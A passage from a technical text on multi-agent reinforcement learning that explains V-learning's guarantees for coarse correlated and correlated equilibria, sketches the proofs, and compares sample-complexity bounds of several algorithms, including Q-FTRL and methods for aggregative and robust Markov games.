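The policy is not Markov, because the episode number k carries information from one step to the next. The players' behavior at x depends on the episode they drew at step 1 and, in a longer game, also on the states they have passed through. As with exact payoffs, drawing only from visits before episode k keeps the mixture consistent with the value estimates.

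The players can train without communicating, since each updates their own tables. But to execute the output policy they need a shared seed, as in one-shot games, because the regret bounds cover only strategies that were played together in the same episode. Broadcasting the seed once before play is enough, because all players see the same states and so count the same visits and make the same draws.

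A drawback of V-learning is that player i must store the strategies from all K episodes, which Jin and colleagues count as HSKA_i numbers. Writing out a general correlated policy instead takes a probability for every joint action at every state and step. With ten players and ten actions each, storing all the players' strategies takes 100 × K numbers per state and step, compared with 10^10 for the joint probabilities, so it uses less memory when K is below 100 million.

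### The guarantee for coarse correlated equilibria

Suppose that every player runs V-learning with the bandit and bonus above for K episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the equilibrium gap of the output policy is at most of order

√( H⁵ S A ι / K ).

V-learning therefore finds an ε-approximate CCE in H⁵SA/ε² episodes, up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The number of players m appears only inside the logarithm ι, so V-learning avoids the curse of multiagents.

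For the ten players above, with S = 5, H = 4 and ε = 0.4 (a tenth of the largest possible total reward), H⁵SA/ε² is 51,200/0.16 = 320,000, far below the 10^10 joint actions available in a single state. The required K could be much higher, because solving for K squares the constant 10 in the bandit's regret bound, which alone contributes a factor of 100. If we measure accuracy as a fraction of H, the dependence on H falls from H⁵ to H³.

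This guarantee covers only the output policy. As Golowich points out, the policies that players use during training need not have low regret over the whole game.

Bai and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a learner can efficiently achieve low regret against arbitrary opponents. In their example, the opponent plays a sequence of random bits, and at each step the learner decides whether to include the current bit in a running parity, which records whether the sum so far is odd or even. At the last step, the opponent plays the parity of a secret subset of the earlier bits, occasionally flipped at random, and the learner earns 1 if its own parity matches. The best policy includes exactly the bits in the secret subset. Finding that subset is the problem of learning parity with noise, which researchers believe is so hard that some cryptographic schemes rely on it. The example only requires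 an opponent that plays a fixed list of actions within each episode, without reacting to the learner.

V-learning is consistent with this result because its bandits have low regret at each state, measured on payoffs that include the current value estimates. This is weaker than low regret over complete policies.

### Why the theorem holds

Consider player i and a state s that the players have visited t times at step h. Applying the update repeatedly gives

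Ṽ_h(s) = Σ_j α_t^j · [ r_j + V_j(s′_j) + β_j ],

where r_j and s′_j are the reward and next state at the jth visit, and V_j is the player's estimate for step h + 1 in that episode.

The first part of the proof establishes that V_h(s) is an upper bound on what player i could earn from s by deviating while the others follow the output policy. The proof goes backward from the last step, so assume the claim for step h + 1. Two errors could make the estimate too low. The sampled payoffs may have been unlucky, which with high probability costs at most order √(H³ι/t). The player may also have chosen worse actions than the best fixed action b, and the weighted regret bound limits this cost to order √(H³A_i ι/t). The bonuses are large enough to cover both. Without truncation, the estimate is therefore at least

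max over b of Σ_j α_t^j · E[ r_{i,h}(s, b, o) + V_j(s′) ],

with the others' actions o drawn from their strategies at the jth visit. By assumption, V_j(s′) is at least what a deviating player could earn from the next step onward, even knowing which visit the seed had drawn. A real deviator does not know this and can do no better. This proves the claim for step h, and truncation does no harm because nobody can earn more than H + 1 − h.

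The second part needs a lower bound on what player i earns by following the output policy. Jin and colleagues define a pessimistic estimate that uses the same samples but starts at 0 and subtracts the bonuses instead of adding them. The players never compute this estimate. Backward induction again shows that it is a valid lower bound, and the argument needs no regret bound because the player does not deviate.

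The difference between the two estimates limits how much the player can gain by deviating. Let δ_h^k be the largest such difference over all players, at the state they reach at step h of episode k. Write k_j for the episode of the jth earlier visit to that state. Once the players have visited the state before, subtracting one update from the other gives, for some constant C,

δ_h^k ≤ Σ_j α_t^j δ_{h+1}^{k_j} + C · √( H³ A ι / t ).

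First visits have no earlier data, and add at most SH per step to the sum over all episodes.

This recursion has the same form as the one for exact payoffs, but with a different local error. Summing over episodes again multiplies the next step's errors by at most 1 + 1/H, so they grow by less than a factor of e over H steps. But t now differs from state to state, and rarely visited states have large errors.

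But rarely visited states also contribute few terms. If the players visit a state N times at step h, the sum 1 + 1/√2 + ⋯ + 1/√N is at most 2√N. For K visits over S states, the total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and it is at most 2√(SK). With 5 states and 10,000 episodes, this bound is about 447, compared with 200 if every visit is to the same state.

The local errors at one step therefore add up to order √(H³SAKι), and the errors over all H steps add up to order √(H⁵SAKι). Dividing by K gives the average difference at the starting state. Since the output policy begins by drawing an episode uniformly, this average bounds its equilibrium gap.

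### Where the five factors of H come from

K depends on the square of the error, so a factor of H in the error becomes H² in the number of episodes.

| Source of the error | Factor in the error | Factor in K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs at a state can be as large as H | H | H² |
| The learning weights favour recent visits | √H | H |
| Errors accumulate over H steps | H | H² |

The factor in the second row arises because an average dominated by recent visits is noisier than a plain average. The squares of the weights add up to as much as 2H/t, compared with 1/t for t equal weights, so the players in effect learn from about t/H visits instead of t.

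Bai and colleagues had one more factor of H because of the bandit's step size. Ignoring constants, two terms dominate the weighted regret after many visits:

H log A/(tη_t) + Aη_t.

Their step size, √(log A/(At)), does not account for the factor of H in the first term, so that term is H times the second. Jin and colleagues multiplied the step size by √H, which makes both terms equal to √(HA log A/t). This reduces the regret bound by a factor of √H and the number of episodes by a factor of H.

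Any algorithm needs at least order H³SA/ε² episodes, so V-learning's bound is too large by at most a factor of H², ignoring logarithms. Jin and colleagues attribute one factor of H to the learning rate and suggest that a finer regret analysis could remove the other. Their current analysis allows payoffs to vary across their whole range at every step, although an episode's total reward never exceeds H. The H⁵ dependence also appears in *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026), which adapts V-learning to games where a player's reward depends only on their own action and an aggregate of the others' actions.

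V-learning has an advantage only with more than one player, when the size of the Q-table starts to matter. With a single player, Q-learning has a bound of order H⁴SA/ε² for the same task, and the best value-iteration methods reach H³SA/ε².

### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the same number of episodes yields an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, and the players no longer need a shared seed. With rewards scaled so that the two players' rewards add up to 1 at each step, their values add up to H. Let g₁ and g₂ be the most that each player could gain by deviating from the correlated output policy. The players' best deviation payoffs then add up to H + g₁ + g₂. Each of these payoffs depends only on the other player's side of the policy, so they stay the same if the players use independent seeds. The players' values also still add up to H, so their possible gains still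 add up to g₁ + g₂. Neither gain can be negative, so each is at most g₁ + g₂.

Jin and colleagues also give a version for these games, monotonic V-learning, whose output is a Markov policy. It changes only the truncation step:

V_h(s) ← min{ H + 1 − h, Ṽ_h(s), V_h(s) }.

Monotonic V-learning never lets its value estimates rise. This is safe because all Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and every estimate is an upper bound on it. Earlier estimates are at least as high as later ones, so they remain upper bounds for the final policy. Each player can therefore replace the nested draws with a single weighted average of their past strategies at each state and step, which takes HSA_i numbers to store instead of HSKA_i. Player 1's average must stop at the visit where player 2's estimate last fell, since that visit fixed the bound on what player 2 can gain, and the reverse holds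 for player 2. The players must exchange these visit numbers after training, so the algorithm is not fully decentralised.

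## Correlated equilibria and other choices of Φ in V-learning

To find a CE instead of a CCE, the players run the same V-learning loop with a different bandit algorithm at each state and a larger bonus. The losses, the value updates and the procedure for playing the output policy stay the same. The new bandit must have low weighted swap regret. After t visits to a state, with high probability,

max over φ of Σ_j α_t^j [ ⟨π_j, ℓ_j⟩ − ⟨φ(π_j), ℓ_j⟩ ] ≤ ξ(t).

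Here π_j is the player's strategy at the jth visit, ℓ_j lists the expected loss of each action at that visit, and φ ranges over all replacement rules. If φ ranged only over the constant maps, this would be the condition for a CCE.

### One learner per action

Jin and colleagues adapt Blum and Mansour's construction, which runs one learner for each action b. The learner for b outputs a distribution q(· | b) to replace b, and the player uses the fixed point π, which satisfies π(a) = Σ_b π(b) q(a | b).

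The player sees the loss of only one action, so all the learners have to work from the same observation. If the player takes action a and incurs loss ℓ, the learner for b records the estimate

ℓ̂(a | b) = π(b) · ℓ / (π(a) + γ_t)

for action a, and 0 for every other action. Each learner then updates its exponential weights as before, and the player computes the new fixed point.

For example, suppose the player's strategy is (0.75, 0.25) and γ_t is 0.05. The player takes action 2 and incurs a loss of 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 0.25 + 0.05 gives 2. The learner for action 1 records a loss of 1.5 for action 2, and the learner for action 2 records 0.5. Together they record 2, as a single learner would with the same γ_t.

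This sharing determines how the regret depends on A. For a single learner with step size η, the two main terms of the weighted regret were H log A/(tη) and Aη. With A learners, the first term becomes A times larger, because each learner pays it separately. The second doesn't grow, because the learners' scaled losses add up to those of one learner. The best step size is now √(H log A/t), and the regret is of order

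A · √(H log A / t), compared with √(HA log A / t) for external regret.

The full bound is 10A · √(H log(A²/δ)/t). With H = 4, A = 10 actions and log(A²/δ) = 10, it falls below 1 after 400,000 visits, compared with 40,000 for the external-regret bandit.

### Updating one learner at a time

Song and colleagues use a different bandit algorithm, based on a two-step sampling scheme that Ito published in 2020. The learners again propose distributions, and the player again computes the fixed point π. The player then draws a learner b from π and an action a from that learner's proposal q(· | b). Only learner b records the loss, divided by the sum of q(a | b) and a small constant.

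Actions drawn this way still have distribution π. In the earlier two-action example, the proposals were (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), and the fixed point was (0.75, 0.25). The player takes action 2 with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.25, as required.

V-learning's weights complicate the scheme because a visit's weight depends on how often the players have visited the state, not on how often the player has drawn a particular learner. In Ito's version, a learner computes its next proposal immediately after an update. In V-learning, this would require knowing in advance when the player will next draw that learner. Song and colleagues therefore have every learner compute a new proposal at each visit, using the current weight, and the player discards the proposals of the learners it did not draw.

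This version shows why the bound for swap regret is larger than the bound for external regret. Ignoring the weights, suppose that over 10,000 visits the player draws each of ten learners 1,000 times. Each learner's total regret is of order √(10 × 1,000) = 100, so their combined regret is of order 1,000. A single learner making all 10,000 choices would have regret of about √(10 × 10,000) ≈ 316, which is smaller by a factor of √10, or √A in general.

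Song and colleagues' regret bound is larger than Jin and colleagues' by a factor of √H, so the number of episodes needed scales as H⁶ instead of H⁵. Song and colleagues bound every weight by the largest one, which is about 2H/t. Jin and colleagues do this only for the first of the two regret terms. For the second, they use the fact that the weights add up to 1, then choose the step size to balance the two terms.

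### The theorem and its extra factor of A

With the first of these bandits and the bonus β_t = c · A_i √(H³ι/t), Jin and colleagues prove that the output policy's gap to a CE is, with high probability, at most of order

A · √( H⁵ S ι / K ).

V-learning therefore finds an ε-approximate CE in H⁵SA²/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the number of players still appears only in the logarithm. For the ten players in the earlier example, with S = 5, H = 4 and ε = 0.4, the formula gives 3.2 million episodes, ten times as many as for a CCE. (The last line of the preprint's proof refers to a best response instead of a best strategy modification, but the argument covers strategy modifications.)

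The extra factor of A comes entirely from the bandit. Its regret is larger by √A, and the number of episodes depends on the square of the regret. The same ratio appeared in one-shot games with all payoffs visible.

Neither paper shows that the factor is necessary. For all their objectives, Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound of H³SA/ε², which is linear in A. Song and colleagues call the extra factor "expected" because CE is the stricter notion, but they leave lower bounds to future work.

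In two-player zero-sum games, V-learning with the ordinary bandit algorithm reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is also an approximate CE, without the extra factor. The factor therefore can't be explained by CE being a stricter condition alone. As with exact payoffs, a lower bound on swap regret against an adversary would not settle whether the factor is necessary in general.

### Restricting the maps to Φ

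Jin and colleagues state their theorem only for the set of all replacement rules, but one can extend it to other choices of Φ by checking each line of their proof.

As before, a permitted modification applies a map from Φ_i at each history, where Φ_i is a set of linear maps on player i's mixed strategies. The derivation makes three assumptions:

- With high probability, every player's bandit has weighted Φ-regret of at most ξ_Φ(t) after t visits, for every t and at every state and step.
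- The sum ξ_Φ(1) + ⋯ + ξ_Φ(t) is at most Ξ_Φ(t), where Ξ_Φ is a concave function.
- The weighted average of the bonuses after t visits is of order H · ξ_Φ(t) + √(H³ι/t), with a large enough constant.

As in the proof for CCE, the main claim is that V_h(s) is an upper bound, here on what player i could earn from state s under any permitted modification of the output policy. The lines about repeated updates and sampling error involve no deviation, so they hold for any Φ. Assuming the claim holds for step h + 1, only the other three lines need checking.

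1. The regret bound replaces the player's strategies π_j with φ(π_j), for the best φ in Φ_i, at a cost of at most H · ξ_Φ(t), which the bonuses cover. The original proof uses swap regret here, but Φ-regret is enough.
2. By assumption, V_j(s′), the player's estimate for the next state at visit j, is at least the value of the best permitted modification from step h + 1, against the policy that follows visit j.
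3. It remains to show that no permitted modification can earn more from s than these bounds allow. At s the player applies a single map from Φ_i, whichever visit the seed has drawn, because the player does not know the visit. Once the game reaches s′, the rest of the modification consists of maps for later histories, all of them in Φ_i. It is therefore a permitted modification from step h + 1, and earns at most as much as the best one.

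Only line 3 depends on how the permitted deviations combine over time. Jin and colleagues omit this step for CE, noting that it resembles the one for CCE, but Song and colleagues write it out. The step works for any Φ_i because the restriction applies separately at each history.

The rest of the proof changes very little. The lower bound on what an obedient player earns involves no deviations, and the recursion for the difference between the two bounds is the same with ξ_Φ in place of the swap-regret bound. The equilibrium gap is therefore at most of order

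(H²S/K) · Ξ_Φ(K/S) + √( H⁵ S ι / K ).

If the bandit's Φ-regret is of order √(H C ι/t), where C ≥ 1 depends on Φ, the players need about H⁵SC/ε² episodes. Setting C = A gives the CCE result, and setting C = A² gives the CE result.

### What the general bound implies

With the ordinary bandit algorithm, V-learning already reaches a stronger equilibrium than a CCE in H⁵SA/ε² episodes. This is the notion between CCE and CE described earlier, in which a deviating player may follow the recommendations at some histories and ignore them at others. It corresponds to a Φ_i that consists of the constant maps and the identity map. The identity map contributes zero regret, so the regret over Φ_i is the larger of external regret and zero, and the bound for external regret still applies.

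For a set of N maps, a rough calculation suggests that C is about A log N. The player can run exponential weights over the maps and play the fixed point of their weighted average. At the fixed point, noise in the estimated losses contributes a term proportional to A, regardless of N. Balancing this term against log N gives an expected average regret of order √(A log N/t) when all visits have equal weight. A full result would need a high-probability bound with V-learning's weights.

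With ten actions, log N is about 2.3 for the constant maps, 4.5 for the 90 single replacements and 23 for all ten billion rules. In general there are A^A rules, and log(A^A) = A log A, so this calculation gives the same extra factor of A for a CE. Maintaining ten billion weights is impractical, so both papers use A separate learners instead.

Line 3 of the proof also allows the player to remember earlier recommendations. The upper bound already assumes that, before the next step begins, the player learns which visit the seed drew. Once the player knows this, earlier recommendations contain no further information about how the others will play. The CE guarantee therefore extends to CE with memory, which is stronger.

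### Deviations that link states

The derivation does not cover deviations in which a player's action at one state depends on the recommendation at a state the player has not reached. Suppose the game moves to state x or state y with equal probability. Two fair coins, tossed before the episode, determine the recommendations. Player 1's recommendation is the result of the first coin at x and of the second coin at y. At x, player 2 plays the result of the second coin, and player 1 earns 1 for matching it. All other rewards are 0.

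Obeying the recommendations earns player 1 an average of 1/4, since the game reaches x half the time and the actions then match half the time. No replacement rule at x does better, because the first coin contains no information about the second. But a player who can read the whole policy could use the rule "at x, play what the policy recommends at y", which makes the actions always match at x and earns an average of 1/2.

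The bandit at x uses only the strategies and losses at x, so it cannot measure regret against this rule. If a policy is described by its action probabilities at each state, the rule is a linear map that copies the probabilities at y to x. Low regret at each state therefore does not give low regret against all linear maps on whole policies.

Other links between states cause no difficulty. For example, the rule "replace Left with Right at every state" ties the player's choices together, but the map it applies at each history depends only on the current recommendation. The theorem covers this rule as long as that map belongs to Φ_i.

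### Testing deviations with a neural network

V-learning needs a separate bandit for every state, which isn't feasible when the states are, for example, images. In *Phi-Actor-Critic*, Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) replace the per-state tables with neural networks. Their Φ contains all replacements of one action by another. They also want to influence which equilibrium the players reach, because a game can have many correlated equilibria and some give everyone a low reward.

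Each player has an actor, a network that chooses actions from the player's own observations. During training, a shared critic sees all the players' observations and actions and has two outputs. One estimates the Q-values. The other predicts, for every alternative action a′, the regret

max{ 0, Q_i(s, a′, o) − Q_i(s, a, o) },

where a is the action taken and o the actions of the others. A single pass through the network gives the regrets for all alternatives, so the method doesn't have to replay the game with each action changed.

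The actor becomes more likely to choose actions with high accumulated regret. Training maximises the sum of the players' Q-values, subject to a limit of 0.15 on the average size of each player's regret vector. When a player's average exceeds the limit, a penalty on that player's regret grows until the regret falls.

This regret differs from the quantity in the definition of a CE. In a CE, no player can gain by switching, on average over the others' actions, but the formula sets negative gains to zero before averaging. In the CE of Chicken described earlier, a row player told to play Top gains 1 by switching if the column player is cautious and loses 2 otherwise. The first case is twice as likely, so these cancel on average. Because the formula drops the losses, it assigns this exact CE an average regret of 0.5 per player, above the limit of 0.15.

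Lee and colleagues acknowledge two other approximations. First, they test a deviation by changing one action and assuming play then continues under the current policy. They describe this as a local approximation that fits best when policies and deviations depend only on the current state. Small local gains can also add up, so a player who can gain 0.01 at each of 500 steps may gain 5 in total. V-learning's value estimates, by contrast, include the possible gains from later deviations.

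The second approximation replaces average regret with a moving average that favours recent play. In the smaller experiments, a past regret loses half its weight after about 138 updates. Lee and colleagues say the moving average is meant to stabilise training and has no convergence guarantee of its own. Their theoretical argument also assumes the critic's errors are bounded.

Lee and colleagues compared the method with several standard ones in simulated particle worlds, over five runs each. In Spread, the players cooperate to cover landmarks without colliding. In Tag, some players chase others. They measured unfairness by the regret gap, which is the difference between players' cumulative regrets.

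| Task | Method | Reward | Cumulative regret | Regret gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Φ-Actor-Critic | −42.2 | 460 | 261 |
| Spread | MADDPG | −53.6 | 2,178 | 165 |
| Spread | MAPPO | −55.7 | 988 | 528 |
| Spread | QMIX | −88.5 | 390 | 248 |
| Spread | COMA | −91.2 | 44 | 40 |
| Tag | Φ-Actor-Critic | 12.6 | 482 | 54 |
| Tag | MADDPG | 6.8 | 1,410 | 2,322 |
| Tag | MAPPO | 227.7 | 1,085 | 2,192 |

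Φ-Actor-Critic earned the highest reward in Spread, though QMIX and COMA had lower regret. In Tag it had by far the smallest regret gap, but MAPPO's reward was about 18 times as high. Removing the regret term from the actor barely changed the reward in Tag but raised cumulative regret from 482 to 1,933, with a standard deviation of about 2,007 between runs.

The largest test was Harvest, where apples grow back only if the players leave enough apples nearby. Φ-Actor-Critic collected a total reward of 134, compared with 117 for MAPPO and 94 for QMIX. MAPPO divided its reward more equally. On an index that combines total reward with equality, Φ-Actor-Critic scored 99.4 and MAPPO 95.5, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of MAPPO's scores (7.6).

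Lee and colleagues also report that the players learned to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only CE of the one-shot game. Either the players had learned to punish defection in later rounds, or the reward for joint welfare outweighed the limit on regret, in which case the outcome is efficient but not an equilibrium.

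In Harvest, the estimated gap to a CE stayed low throughout training, but the estimate came from the same critic used to train the players. If the critic fails to detect a profitable deviation, the estimate won't include it. A more independent test would be to fix the other players' policies and train a new player to exploit them.

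## How many samples are needed

The number of samples needed to learn an equilibrium depends partly on how the players collect data. In V-learning, the players play episodes, each with H transitions from one state to the next. Some other algorithms can query a simulator for any state and joint action, and researchers count their samples in transitions. Multiplying the number of episodes by H gives the number of transitions.

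The example throughout is a game with H = 10 steps, S = 100 states and ten players with ten actions each. The target accuracy is ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible total reward. The figures leave out const ​and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing algorithms but understate the number of samples needed.

### Paying for every joint action

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, gave the first sample bounds for games with any number of players and arbitrary rewards. Their algorithm is a centralised form of value iteration. A controller that sees all the players' actions and rewards does two things in every episode:

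1. It estimates the transition probabilities from the data so far. Working back from the last step, it computes an optimistic Q-value for every state and joint action, and solves the resulting one-shot game at each state.
2. It has the players follow the resulting policy for one episode, and adds the observed transitions to the data.

The controller can solve the one-shot games for a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE, and the output is a Markov policy that approximates the same kind of equilibrium. In each case the algorithm needs about

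H⁴S² · A₁A₂⋯A_m / ε²

episodes. In the example this is 10⁴ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁰ × 10² = 10²⁰, which would take about three million years at a million episodes per second.

For two-player zero-sum games, Liu and colleagues proved a bound of H³SA₁A₂/ε², which is smaller by a factor of HS. This is probably because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so they could compare their estimates with one fixed target. For small enough ε, the bound is also lower than V-learning's if one player has fewer than H² actions. Value iteration is therefore a good choice for two players, and becomes impractical only as the number of players grows.

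Another advantage of estimating the whole game is that the estimate can be reused. Liu and colleagues describe a version for zero-sum games that explores without any rewards. From the same data, it can find approximate equilibria for N games that share transition probabilities but have different rewards, and the number of samples needed depends on N only through log N. V-learning would have to start again for each game.

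Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the cost for many players to H⁴S · A₁A₂⋯A_m/ε² transitions. That is 10¹⁸ in the example, compared with 10²¹ for value iteration, but the product of the action numbers remains. (Their survey of earlier work lists V-learning's bounds with this product too, although the original papers prove bounds that depend only on the largest action set.)

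Their main result is for two-player zero-sum games, and its bound holds only above a large minimum number of samples, called the burn-in cost. With ten actions per player and the same S and H, this minimum is SA₁A₂H¹⁰ = 10¹⁴ transitions, so the bound applies only for ε below about 0.001. By their count, the zero-sum bound of Liu and colleagues also has a burn-in cost of 10¹² transitions in this game, and applies for ε below about 0.01.

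### Three versions of V-learning

V-learning finds a CCE in H⁵SA/ε² episodes, or 10¹⁰ in the example. At a million episodes per second, this takes less than three hours. Three groups extended V-learning to many players in 2021 using different bandit algorithms, which affects their bounds.

Song and colleagues give the same bound for CCE as Jin and colleagues. For CE, Song and colleagues' bound has an extra factor of H, which raises the number of episodes in the example from 10¹¹ to 10¹².

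Mao and Başar, in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, cover only CCE and need H⁶SA/ε² episodes, or 10¹¹. Their bandit uses online mirror descent instead of follow-the-regularised-leader. The latter recomputes the strategy from the total of all past losses, multiplied by the current step size. Mirror descent adjusts the current strategy using only the latest loss:

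π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a) · exp( −η_t ℓ̂_t(a) ).

The two methods produce the same strategies with a constant step size and an entropy regulariser, but they differ when the step size shrinks. If η_t = 1/√t and we ignore V-learning's weights, then after 10,000 visits mirror descent still multiplies the first loss by 1, while the other method multiplies it by 0.01. Early noise can therefore distort mirror descent's strategy for a long time. Mao and Başar use a stabilised version of mirror descent, which pulls the strategy slightly back towards its starting point at each update, so the influence of early losses fades.

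Mao and Başar assume that players need not know that other players exist. The only common knowledge they assume is an upper bound on the size of the largest action set.

### What no algorithm can avoid

Any algorithm that learns from episodes needs at least on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, or 10⁸ in the example. This lower bound comes from single-player problems, which are Markov games in which the other players' actions have no effect. An algorithm that can learn a CCE of any Markov game must therefore be able to solve them too.

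In rough outline, the player chooses in each episode when to act, in which state, and with which action, so there are about HSA combinations. All but one lead with probability 1/2 to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. The remaining combination, which is secret, has a chance of success higher by ε/H, and missing it lowers the player's total reward by about ε. Detecting this difference takes about H²/ε² tries of each combination, and each episode allows only one try. In the example, 10,000 combinations with 10,000 tries each require 10⁸ episodes.

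In the example, V-learning's bound is 100 times as large for CCE and 1,000 times as large for CE.

A polynomial number of samples is enough to learn a CE or a CCE, but learning a Nash equilibrium can require a number that grows exponentially with the number of players. Song and colleagues cite results by Chen, Cheng and Tang and by Rubinstein for this lower bound, which holds even for one-shot games with two actions per player and no noise in the payoffs. Unlike PPAD-hardness, which concerns computing time, the bound applies even to a learner with unlimited computing power.

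Song and colleagues found an exception in Markov potential games. In these games there is a single function Φ of the players' policies, and whenever one player changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. Games in which all players receive the same reward are an example. Their algorithm starts from arbitrary deterministic policies and repeats two steps:

1. Each player in turn learns a near-best response while the others keep their policies fixed, which is an ordinary single-player problem.
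2. The player with the largest estimated gain switches to the new policy. If no estimated gain exceeds ε/2, the algorithm stops.

Allowing for errors in the estimates, each switch raises Φ by at least ε/4. If Φ lies between 0 and Φ_max, there can be at most 4Φ_max/ε switches. The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium in deterministic policies, so the players need no shared seed. For small ε, the cost is

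Φ_max · H³S(A₁ + ⋯ + A_m)/ε³

episodes, where Φ_max is at most mH. In the example this is 10¹², but a second term with S²/ε² in place of S/ε³ is ten times as large and brings the total to about 10¹³. That is a thousand times the cost of a CCE, but far below 10²⁰.

### Learning with a simulator

A simulator removes the problem of exploration. In the combination lock described earlier, a learner could query the states in the second half directly.

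Chen and colleagues report that, even with a simulator, estimating the whole game from equally many samples of every joint action takes H⁴S · A₁A₂⋯A_m/ε² transitions for ε up to √H. This is 10¹⁸ in the example, so a simulator alone does not remove the curse of multiagents.

Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, avoid the curse by choosing the queries adaptively. Their algorithm, Q-FTRL, finishes the last step of the game before it starts on the one before, and so on back to the first. At each step it runs K rounds. In round k, for each player i, state s and action a of that player:

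1. The other players draw their actions from their current strategies, and the simulator returns a next state s′ for the resulting joint action.
2. Player i computes q^k(s, a), the reward plus the estimated value of s′, and uses it to update a running average Q^k(s, a).
3. Player i's next strategy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(η_{k+1} Q^k(s, a)).

The samples therefore concentrate on joint actions that the players are likely to use. In the example, a round takes 100 queries per state, while trying every joint action once would take 10¹⁰. A player also sees a sample for each of their own actions, whereas in V-learning they see one only for the action they chose.

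After K rounds, the algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of each state. Writing L for a logarithmic factor and c for a constant, the bonus is

β_{i,h}(s) = c · √(L³/(KH)) · Σ_k α_k^K [ Var(q^k(s, ·)) + H ],

where the variance is over player i's actions, drawn from the strategy in round k, and the weights α_k^K add up to 1. V-learning's bonus depends only on the number of visits. This one is small at states where the player's likely actions have similar estimated payoffs.

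The variance could be as large as H² at any one step, but not at all of them. Along an episode, these variances are roughly the parts of the variance of the player's total reward. The total lies between 0 and H, so they add up to at most order H². Adding H at each of the H steps contributes another H². Apart from logarithms, the bonuses over an episode then come to about

H²/√(KH) = √(H³/K),

which is below ε after K = H³/ε² rounds. An analysis that used only the range of the payoffs would have an error of about H/√K at every step, or H²/√K in total, and would need H⁴/ε² rounds.

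Q-FTRL's learning rate reduces the number of samples needed by another factor of H. V-learning uses a rate of about H/t to give less weight to early, inaccurate estimates of the values at later steps. In Q-FTRL those values are already final, so a rate of order (log K)/k is enough, and each average draws on many more rounds.

The total cost for a CCE is

H⁴S(A₁ + ⋯ + A_m)/ε²

transitions, or 10¹⁰ in the example, compared with 10¹¹ for V-learning. The guarantee covers every ε up to H and holds from every starting state. The output is a Markov policy, because the players respond to a single fixed policy for the later steps. To play it, they jointly draw a new round at each state they visit. Learning a Markov CCE from episodes costs considerably more.

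Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound of H⁴SA/ε² transitions, which is 10⁹ in the example. The lower bound for learning from episodes is the same when counted in transitions. Q-FTRL is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors if the number of players is fixed or grows only logarithmically with the other quantities. It is also optimal for Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games.

With many players, the number of samples Q-FTRL needs depends on the sum of the players' action counts, while the lower bound depends only on the largest. Chen and colleagues list closing this gap as an open question and conjecture that the lower bound is achievable, since V-learning already depends only on the largest action count. However, V-learning needs more samples in long games. The sum arises because each player in Q-FTRL draws separate samples, whereas one episode of V-learning gives feedback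 to every player.

### Rewards that depend on an aggregate

*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games*, from March 2026, adapts V-learning to the aggregative games mentioned earlier, where other players affect a player's reward only through an aggregate, such as the sum or average of their actions. For example, a driver's travel time depends on how many cars use the same road, not whose cars they are. The next state may still depend on the whole joint action.

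The algorithm divides the visits to each state into stages, like the earlier stage-based method for exact payoffs, but it multiplies the stage length by λ(1 + 1/H) after each stage instead of by 1 + 1/H. The multiplier λ is at most 1 and depends on how much the aggregate fluctuated during the stage. Larger fluctuations lead to longer stages.

The bound for a CCE is H⁵SA/ε² episodes, the same as for V-learning in general games, so the special structure does not provably reduce the number of episodes needed. This is unsurprising because the only information V-learning uses about the other players is their effect on the player's own payoff. The new algorithm needs more information than V-learning, since the players must also observe the aggregate.

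The pseudocode also appears to contain a mistake. It starts with stages of length H and rounds each new length down. With H = 10 and λ = 0.95, the second stage would have length 10.45, which rounds down to 10, so the stages never grow. The bonus then never shrinks, and the value estimates stay at their maximum. This happens for every λ below 1, so the bound requires a different rounding rule or a longer first stage.

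### Uncertain transition probabilities

A simulator may not match the environment where the players will eventually act. In a robust Markov game, each player therefore evaluates a policy by its worst-case value over a set of possible transition probabilities. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, November 2026) allows an adversary to move up to a fraction ρ_i of the probability from some next states to others, separately for every step, state and joint action. In a robust CCE, no player can improve their worst-case value by ignoring the recommendations.

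Wang's algorithm finds a robust CCE with about

SAH⁵D⁴/ε⁴ transitions, where D = max_i min{H, 1/ρ_i}.

D bounds how much the worst-case values of different states can differ. The adversary can always send a fraction ρ of the probability to the worst state, so the difference between later values is multiplied by at most 1 − ρ at each step. These differences add up to at most 1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + ⋯ = 1/ρ. If every ρ_i is 0.2 in the example, D is 5.

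A single sampled next state no longer gives an unbiased estimate of a payoff. Suppose two next states are worth 0 and 1, and ρ = 1/2. One joint action leads to the first state and another to the second. The worst-case values of these actions are 0 and 1/2, so if the other players choose between them with equal probability, the correct payoff is 1/4. But if we mix the two transition distributions before taking the worst case, each state has probability 1/2, and the adversary can move all of the second state's probability to the first, which gives a payoff of 0.

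Wang solves this by sampling in batches. In each round, the players draw one joint action and the simulator returns n next states for it. Every player computes a worst-case payoff from the same batch and passes it to a bandit algorithm. The bias is at most D/(2√n), however many states there are.

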